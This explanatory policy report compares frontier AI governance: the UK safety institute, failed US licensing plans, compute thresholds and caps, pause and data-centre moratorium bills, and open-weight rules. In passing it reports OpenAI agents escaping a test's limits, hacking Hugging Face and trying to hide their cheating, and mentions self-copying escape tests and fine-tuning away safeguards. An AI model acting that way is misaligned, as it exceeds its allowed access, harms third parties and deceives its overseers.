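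*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published that same month by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains the strongest official criticism of the arrangement. The committee has eleven members from three parties, and most of them, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee calls AISI's work invaluable and wants to protect it, but points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

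The year's events bear out the first two of these concerns. Mythos 5.1 showed that a company could skip the test. In an incident in July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In the September letter, the science committee's chair asked the minister what reporting rules applied to such a case and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The hardest case would be a disagreement between AISI and a company over whether a model is safe to release. The public record contains no clear example, which could mean that companies listen to the testers or, equally, that such disputes stay private.

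The committee lists ten gaps in the British system. Besides the lack of a legal right of access, they include the absence of:

- agreed limits on acceptable risk
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- adequate protection for whistleblowers

A legal right of access would close only one of these gaps, and the MPs say that no single approach is enough. They want specific rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse, a framework of digital rights and an international convention. They also acknowledge that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's legal reach, which is a difficulty for all British proposals in this field.

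The government has moved some way towards them. The clause it proposed in October would create a right to inspect and test, if Parliament passes it. On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for the UK's coming G20 presidency (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One is independent verification by experts who might work inside the AI companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work. Burnham replied that the principles drew on his recent conversations with the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed.

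## Why did proposals to license frontier AI fail between 2023 and 2025?

Unlike a safety institute, a licensing authority could keep a dangerous model off the market. Between 2023 and 2025, a group of researchers, senators from both parties and the chief executive of OpenAI proposed some form of licensing for the United States, but Congress never voted on licensing.

### From training run to revoked licence

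*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how a licensing system might work. Its 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorse every part of the paper. They treat licensing as the strictest of several options, which include voluntary certification and a regulator that fines companies for breaking safety rules. They would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules seem unable to control.

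Their licence would cover general-purpose models that might be able to do serious damage, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They suggest starting with models that advance the state of the art and using training compute to identify them. They admit this definition is too imprecise for a law.

A developer might need permission twice. Before training, it would apply for a development licence and show, for example, that it can protect the model weights from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and has assessed the risks of the planned run. Anderljung and colleagues want licensing to start before training because someone could steal a model before its release, and because companies often use a model internally well before releasing it.

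Before a wide release, the developer would apply for a deployment licence. It would test the model for dangerous abilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer and users intend, and outside experts would run their own tests. What happens next depends on the results:

- If severe harm looks extremely unlikely, the company can release the model without special restrictions.
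- If the results are inconclusive, it can release the model but must monitor it closely, perhaps for a year.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, it must add safeguards, such as identity checks on customers.
- If the risk is severe and the company cannot confidently reduce it, it must not release the model and should consider deleting it.

The developer would keep its licence only while it followed the rules. It might repeat a lighter version of the tests every three months and before each large update, since users keep finding new ways to get more out of a released model. The authority could demand documents, inspect sites and order audits. It could also revoke the licence, as financial regulators can revoke a bank's, so the developer would need to be able to withdraw its model at short notice. Anderljung and colleagues take no position on which agency should have these powers.

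Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a much shorter plan in September 2023. The text published by Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To qualify for a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing their data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

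Blumenthal and Hawley did not explain how the body would judge applications or withdraw licences. They also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, although an authority that only keeps a register cannot refuse anyone. Their proposal named GPT-4, so it covered a model that was already on sale. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, thought licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers too much for the risks involved.

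### Two years in the Senate

Blumenthal and Hawley had led a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether AI tools should need a licence, as nuclear plants do. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to revoke it. He told another senator that a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and that independent auditors should check the results.

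Altman attached conditions to his licensing proposal that later accounts often leave out. He said the licence was meant for models much more powerful than those of the time, and he wanted to leave room for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers. He thought compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that dangerous abilities would be a more accurate test. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", which left open the option of registration, a much weaker requirement.

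The other witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, but the year ended without a vote. In spring 2024 four other senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, proposed federal oversight of the development and deployment of the largest models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes the plan as a starting point for discussion. The plan left open whether a new agency or a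 coordinating body would be in charge.

Senate leaders meanwhile moved more slowly. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and three colleagues held nine forums with outside experts in the autumn of 2023 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). They published a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024, almost exactly a year after Altman's testimony. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation but contained few explicit safeguards, according to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*. The senators asked committees to consider rules based on what models can do, and left them to write any bills.

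The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, feared that this would delay legislation until it was too late. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed a licensing system in which developers would have to prove that a model was fit for release and auditors could block it. But the legislative calendar made such a proposal difficult to pass. The law firm Steptoe's *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap* predicted that senators would keep major AI provisions out of the year's must-pass bills for fear of sinking those bills.

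Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the commerce committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican opposed to most AI regulation. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also warned against requiring approval in advance.

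Cruz's question invited that answer, and Altman spent much of his reply on access to data, chips and infrastructure, hardly mentioning safety tests. He also told another senator that risk-based regulation made sense. But his position had clearly changed since 2023, when he wanted a federal agency to enforce safety standards. In 2025 he said the country did not need NIST to set them, though it could help. The blogger TheZvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the political mood. That is plausible, though Altman had already warned in 2023 that an agency might slow American companies and let China move faster. He shifted again in 2026. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called close work with the safety institutes increasingly important, but the review he was discussing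 was voluntary.

### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licensing often pointed to industries that already need permission. Anderljung and colleagues added a less familiar case, the US programme that controls who may hold dangerous pathogens.

| Licensed activity | Where the comparison with frontier AI holds | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a medicine | The maker must make its case before millions of people use the product | A medicine has a fixed formula and stated uses; a model has countless uses and its developer keeps changing it |
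| Testing and flying aircraft | Experimental aircraft need special certification because testing is itself risky | Engineers know how aircraft fail and can measure them against settled standards |
| Running a nuclear plant | A few companies run costly facilities, and an accident could harm people who never accepted the risk | Nobody can copy a reactor onto a hard drive |
| Holding dangerous pathogens | The danger begins with possession, and a thief could make more copies | Officials work from a list of known pathogens; no such list exists for models |

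The comparisons with aviation and other licensed industries support licensing AI in principle, but they give less help with how to do it. Governments often require permission for products that could kill people who had no say in the risk, and the company usually has to supply the evidence that its product is safe. An aviation regulator can ground a plane because it knows what makes a wing safe, whereas in 2023 no regulator knew as much about what makes a language model safe.

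These systems also took time to develop, and disasters often prompted them. In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people, Congress first required drug makers to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. AI had caused no comparable disaster when the Senate considered licensing it.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection was that there was no agreed safety test. Even the Future of Life Institute conceded that there were no established benchmarks for hazardous behaviour, short of extensive testing on many measures. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies submit 100 models, two of them dangerous, and that a test fails 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. An authority relying on this test would reject, on average, 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. Fewer than one in six of the rejected models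 would be dangerous, and the authority would still occasionally approve a dangerous one.

Supporters replied that an authority can check some things without testing the model, such as whether the company guards its weights and reports incidents. They added that it can respond to an unclear result with a conditional licence instead of a refusal, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest. Both measures would help, but a licence granted on those terms mainly certifies that the company is careful. The Future of Life Institute proposed putting the burden of proof on the developer. Unclear evidence would then count against the developer, but it would be no clearer, and an authority that applied the rule strictly might approve nothing.

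Critics also suspected large companies of wanting licences to keep out rivals. Marcus warned the senators of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, and said that heavy paperwork could leave only the big players in business. Altman also said that rules should not impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers with a threshold, but a threshold based on capability is hard to maintain as costs fall. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to build would cost $1 million two years later, and a fixed threshold that at first covered only the largest companies would soon cover start-ups. The authority could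 raise the threshold, but it might then exempt capabilities that are still dangerous, such as the ability to help make biological weapons.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for small developers and waiting periods before officials can join the companies they regulated. These measures would reduce the advantage of large companies but probably not remove it.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they publish them, so a rule that every licensed model must be easy to withdraw would amount to a ban on open-weight release for the models it covers. No subsidy could solve this problem. Supporters replied that the rule would apply only at the frontier and exempt smaller open models. That would protect most researchers and hobbyists, but not a company whose business is to give away a model as good as the best closed ones.

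Several senators who wanted a new agency doubted that it could keep up. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so an authority that approved every version would face about 50 applications a year for each model. It could avoid this by reviewing only large updates or by licensing the company instead of the model, which Anderljung and colleagues mention as a possibility. The staffing problem is also less hopeless than it looked in 2023, because AISI has since managed to recruit capable testers. But a licensing agency would also have to write decisions that can survive a lawsuit, which AISI does not.

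The objection about China gained force between the two hearings. In 2023 Graham said that any system would fall short if it left China out, and Altman thought that American control over chips could bring other countries into a common standard. By 2025 Altman was saying that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time", and Smith argued that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Delay would be especially harmful in such a race, but how harmful depends on the type of licence. A company waiting for a deployment licence loses sales but can carry on training its next model, whereas a development licence would hold up research. But a development licence would probably also require better protection against theft, which would make it harder for China to copy American models. Chinese companies needed official approval for their public AI services, so the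 United States would not have been alone in making its developers wait.

Finally, a licence to publish software might violate the right to free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or requiring permission before someone speaks. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* in 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a licence to export encryption source code. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never settled the question. In 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech but that judges should also consider what the code does.

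Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because people cannot read them to learn an idea. A licence that depended on whether a model could help build a weapon would probably stand a fair chance in court, but one that depended on a model's political output would not. Altman had suggested the ability to change people's beliefs as one possible threshold for licensing. A licence based on that threshold would be the most vulnerable, because much of the purpose of free speech is to change people's beliefs.

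### Certification by private bodies

In April 2025 Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, proposed a way around many of these problems. Under his plan the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A frontier developer could choose to submit to one of them. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, it would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misused its models. The developer could still face claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws.

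Ball proposes certifying companies instead of individual models, so a weekly update would not need a new certificate. Competing bodies could try different methods, whereas a single agency might lock in a bad one. Developers that disliked the terms could opt out, which would also make the scheme easier to defend on free-speech grounds.

The main weakness is that the reward depends on how much companies fear being sued. If a developer faces a 2% chance each year of losing $5 billion over its customers' misuse, protection is worth about $100 million a year, and a $20 million certificate is worth buying. If the chance is only 0.1%, protection is worth $5 million and the developer has no financial reason to join. A company that joins might also look for the most lenient certifier, though Ball anticipates this and includes safeguards against it. People harmed by misuse would lose a possible claim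 against a certified developer. Private certification could strengthen voluntary testing, but it would not let regulators stop an uncertified company from releasing a dangerous model, as licensing was meant to do.

### Merits, authority or votes?

The lack of a safety test, the pace of updates and the impossibility of recalling open weights were problems with licensing itself, and good reasons to keep a licence narrow or build up testing first. They do not explain why Congress did not vote, because legislators never got as far as choosing between detailed versions. In September 2024, a year after the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) was released, AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as proposed but not enacted.

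Lack of legal authority was an obstacle mainly for the president, who could order agencies to write standards but had no clear power to make companies get a licence before releasing a model. Congress could have granted that power and required licences for companies in the United States, even though it could not have removed the constitutional doubts about speech or extended American law to developers in China.

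Supporters of licensing also needed votes in Congress, and they started with some advantages. The idea had backers in both parties, and Anderljung and colleagues cite two polls in which 52% and 70% of Americans favoured government approval of some AI systems before release. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and it would have been hard to win that many for a new agency with power over a fast-growing industry, even with a finished bill. Schumer's group chose not to write a bill. At the time, Democrats held the Senate and the White House and Altman was still on record in favour of licensing, so neither the 2024 election nor his later reversal can explain why the first attempt stalled.

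Supporters had also weakened the case for acting quickly. Altman and most of the researchers wanted licences for future models, not for those already on sale, which gave senators little reason to spend scarce time on a law in 2023 or 2024. By May 2025 the models were much stronger, but the chairman of the committee responsible for much of the federal AI agenda considered even voluntary standards a step towards European regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern in the states up to June 2026, where the strictest frontier-model bills failed and laws closer to what companies already did passed.

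## Why did training compute become a trigger for duties and not a limit?

Licensing was difficult partly because there was no agreed test for whether a model was dangerous. Training compute requires no such test, since a company can calculate it before training starts. The United States in 2023 and the European Union in 2024 both set compute thresholds in their rules for frontier AI, and crossing them brought new duties. The Gladstone plan, by contrast, would have made it illegal to cross its upper limit.

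### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer performs about six operations per parameter (most parameters are model weights). Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token. The other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter once the right answer is known. This gives a standard estimate:

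C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the same figure. That figure is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 38% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the American threshold with a model of that size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens. The formula is approximate, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N includes only the parameters used.

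An inspector can also estimate a training run's compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 44,000 chips about twelve weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Such a run is hard to hide from the company that rents out the chips, which can measure the usage without seeing the model's design or training data.

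### A good filter and a poor verdict

Heim and Koessler defend compute in detail as a regulatory measure. It is easy to calculate and hard to cheat on, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a weaker model. It also tracks cost. At the rental prices they assumed, the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶. Most universities and start-ups therefore fell below a threshold at either level.

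Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, which tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk, but there are exceptions at every step. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should only be an initial filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would decide which safeguards they need. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, whereas a cap attaches the heaviest consequence, a ban, to a crude measure.

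That argument is persuasive but not decisive, because speed is also a crude measure of dangerous driving and most countries set speed limits anyway. However, a compute cap does more harm when it restricts something safe. A careful driver who obeys the speed limit loses a few minutes, whereas a developer whose harmless model would exceed the cap cannot train it.

### What happened at each number

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting duties for companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to tell the government about the work, describe how they protected the model weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not forbid any training run, and a company could continue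 even after reporting an alarming test result.

The order's legal basis helps explain why. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Gladstone plan also considered. The act lets a president collect information from industry for national defence and require companies to fill government orders first. It does not clearly let a president forbid a company from training a model. Biden could therefore set a reporting threshold without Congress, though critics thought even that stretched the law. A cap would almost certainly have needed a new statute.

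Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP. The duty also covered planned training, so it may have applied to a few runs before it ended. The 10²⁶ figure stayed in use after the revocation because American state bills took their high thresholds from it, as CSIS notes.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk large enough to affect the EU's whole market or society. The developer must notify the European Commission and take on further duties, but it can try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

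The best-known call for a limit came before both rules. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The letter named no compute figure, but in compute terms its proposal would have been a temporary cap at about GPT-4's level, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

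The table applies each approach to a model like the largest Llama 3.1, as if all four were in force.

| Approach | Where the line falls | Effect on a model of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | No duty to report |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest |
| Gladstone plan's example | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training is illegal until the agency raises the limit |
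| Pause letter | The power of GPT-4 | Training probably stops for at least six months |

### The case for a hard limit

The main advantage of a cap over a licence is that it would not depend on a reliable safety test. Officials would only need to decide that models beyond a certain size are too poorly understood to build yet. Like a development licence, a cap also takes effect before training, when no model exists yet to steal or lose control of.

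A shared compute limit could also overcome developers' reluctance to pause alone. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) notes in its findings that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said something similar about a slowdown. A compute limit is one of the few promises that rivals could check without reading each other's code. The concentrated supply of hardware would also make compliance easier to check, since almost all the computing power behind notable models depends on chips from a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

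A cap might also slow improvements in training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most big improvements help mainly at large scale, developers held below a cap would lose part of their future efficiency gains along with the extra compute. However, the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the pattern to 10²³, which is 100,000 times more compute and too far to be a sound basis for a law.

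### Choosing the number

Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so a limit would ban many harmless models if set low or allow some dangerous ones if set high. A reporting threshold has the same problem, but an error there results in an unnecessary or missed report.

The right threshold also changes as the field grows. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. It put only two above 10²⁶: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and, by a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios running from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a different method and forecasts 103 to 306 models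 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore have outlawed no known model when Biden signed his order, but by the end of 2026 it would probably have outlawed dozens. Imposing a cap would have been least disruptive before anyone reached it, but the evidence of danger was also weakest then. This is an unusually sharp case of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe.

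### A fixed cap on a moving target

Several newer estimates suggest that compute needs are falling faster than the yearly halving the UK government cited in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found they fall by a factor of two to six each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at how much less compute newer models need to reach an ability that older ones already had.

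The table shows how long each estimate would take to turn a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP into an equally capable one of 10²⁵.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 2.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 1 year (range 7 months to 3.3 years) |
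| MIRI | About 60 times | 7 months |

The estimates vary widely because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become obsolete too quickly to track progress for long. Ho concedes that one of his earlier papers may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed to train a model would fall below the threshold within about three years.

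A fixed cap would still slow progress. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods also triple what each operation achieves every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year for a developer without a cap and threefold for one at the cap. Progress in AI tends to follow ratios, so the fair comparison is on a logarithmic scale, where the capped developer advances at about 40% of the uncapped pace. If methods improve tenfold a year, the figure is nearly 60%. A law that made compute scarce would also give researchers more reason to find methods that use less of it.

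To keep AI capabilities from rising, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. On Ho's central estimate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ within two years. A training run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $700,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used, so a rule written for a few very rich companies would soon apply to university laboratories, which few legislators would vote for in advance.

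### Compute that the cap does not count

Developers have also moved some of their computing to work that a cap on the main training run would not cover. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model after the main run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, since later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute. The AI Act's preamble favours counting all compute used before deployment, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. This broader count is harder to measure, but it has held up better because it includes training done after the main run.

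Neither method counts the compute a model uses when it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token reply uses about a hundred times as much compute as it would by replying at once. The extra reasoning often improves the answer without changing the model's training compute.

Developers can also distil a model, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. In an early example that Ho cites, the small model kept 97% of the large one's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A regulator could add the large model's compute to the small one's total, but only if it knew which model the output came from, and that model might belong to a foreign company.

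### Borders and balance sheets

A national cap on training compute gives developers a reason to train elsewhere. The government could refuse to export chips to countries without a similar cap, but this would work only while it controlled the supply, and would not affect chips already abroad. A treaty would be better, though its members would need a way to check each other's compute figures.

Outsiders cannot currently estimate a model's training compute well. Companies increasingly withhold the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, the two inputs to 6ND. When Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are wrong by an average factor of 2.2. A model estimated at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could easily have used 2.7 × 10²⁵ or 1.3 × 10²⁶, on opposite sides of the American threshold. Inspectors with access to a company's records could do much better. A reporting rule lets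 the company do the calculation itself, since it has little to gain from lying. It may have billions of dollars to gain from lying under a cap, so inspectors would need strong powers in every country that trains large models.

Companies close to the limit or already past it would bear most of the financial loss. Epoch AI estimates that the largest computing clusters under construction in 2025 cost around $10 billion, and in its central scenario a single cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Owners of such clusters could still use them to serve customers or train many smaller models. But they would lose the advantage of training one enormous model, which was a large part of the reason for building the clusters, and slower rivals would have time to catch up.

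A compute cap might still benefit some leading companies if the law let them keep selling existing models that exceeded it, because nobody else could legally train one as large. Making them withdraw those models would take away products that customers already relied on. A reporting threshold avoids this choice because a company can file a late report about an old model.

Better methods and extra reasoning can let a dangerous model stay below a reporting threshold just as they can let it stay below a cap, so they do not by themselves explain why governments preferred thresholds. The harm from setting the number wrong, the lack of legal authority and the loss to the largest developers explain more, because all three problems are much worse under a cap.

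### Bills to pause AI

By early December 2026, no government had enacted a cap on training compute. Members of the US Congress had proposed several ways of pausing AI, but the main proposals would restrict something other than the size of a training run.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest in wording to a limit on compute. It defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills. The Energy Department would run a testing programme and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki mentions nationalisation as a possible response if superintelligence seems likely. But oversight again begins at 10²⁶ operations, and a company could still train a larger model.

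Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. The pause would lead to licensing, because the planned rules would require companies to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

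The proposed ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do, and the summary gives no compute figure. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and those able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. These criteria are closer to the danger than a FLOP count is, but a developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will meet them. Regulators originally turned to compute because of that problem. The bill would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, which might include some existing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack.

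Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

The proposals with the broadest support would restrict the construction of data centres. Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a version in the House. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on several subjects, including government approval of AI products before release, worker protection, and electricity bills. It would also ban the export of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, in an attempt to limit AI development where the moratorium would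 not apply.

This bill would limit the total supply of computing power without limiting individual training runs. A company could still train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP in an existing data centre by training for longer or by using chips that had been serving customers. The bill would also cover facilities that never train a model. It would apply to a site that runs AI at scale, or to one that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

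Support for a national data center moratorium grew after the midterm elections of November 2026. Hawley called on Senate Republicans to pass one before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Days later, leading House Democrats also called for a moratorium, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. Much of the public anger is about electricity prices, water, pollution and noise, and a moratorium could ease that anger without reducing the risk from any particular model.

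By August, New York had passed a moratorium on new data centres and fourteen other states had considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. A moratorium in one state does not cap training, because a developer can rent chips in an existing data centre or build in another state.

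## What became of the proposals on model weights and liability?

Besides a compute cap, the Gladstone plan proposed strict rules on model weights and liability. No government has adopted them. The US government studied restricting model weights, advised against it for the time being, and later began to promote open release. Most of the special liability rules for AI failed, but the ordinary law on negligence and defective products stayed in force.

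### Why nobody can recall a published model

The weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a connection of one gigabit per second can download them in under two hours. Once someone has downloaded them, Meta cannot delete the copy or see what that person does with it. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

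Anyone with a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples. People get around the safeguards on closed models too, but the company running the model can watch for misuse, block the user and fix the flaw.

Running a large model is harder than copying it. An 810-gigabyte model needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so many users rent space in commercial data centres, where court orders can still be enforced. Such orders are less effective against small models or compressed large ones, which need fewer chips.

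Researchers and firms value open weights because the developer gives up control of the model. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier. A university can study the model's internal workings, and a start-up can adapt it to a new language without asking permission. A rule that preserved the developer's control would remove many of these benefits. Giving vetted researchers private access would preserve some of the research, but it would not help the start-up.

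### A test of added risk

Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models, and to recommend a policy. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its answer in July 2024. It looked only at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open release adds, and it counted a risk as marginal only under three conditions:

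- The risk is greater when anyone can download the model than when the developer keeps the weights.
- The risk is greater than that from other technology, such as search engines or small AI models.
- Future open models would add to the risk from models that people can already download.

Suppose a new open model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The model adds nothing if a textbook explains it equally well, or if closed models or an open model from last year explain it just as readily. Banning the new model would then not keep the explanation from anyone.

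The third condition is sensible for any single decision but can mislead over a series of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous one. No single release may seem worth stopping, yet after ten the chance is ten points higher. NTIA partly anticipated this and warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

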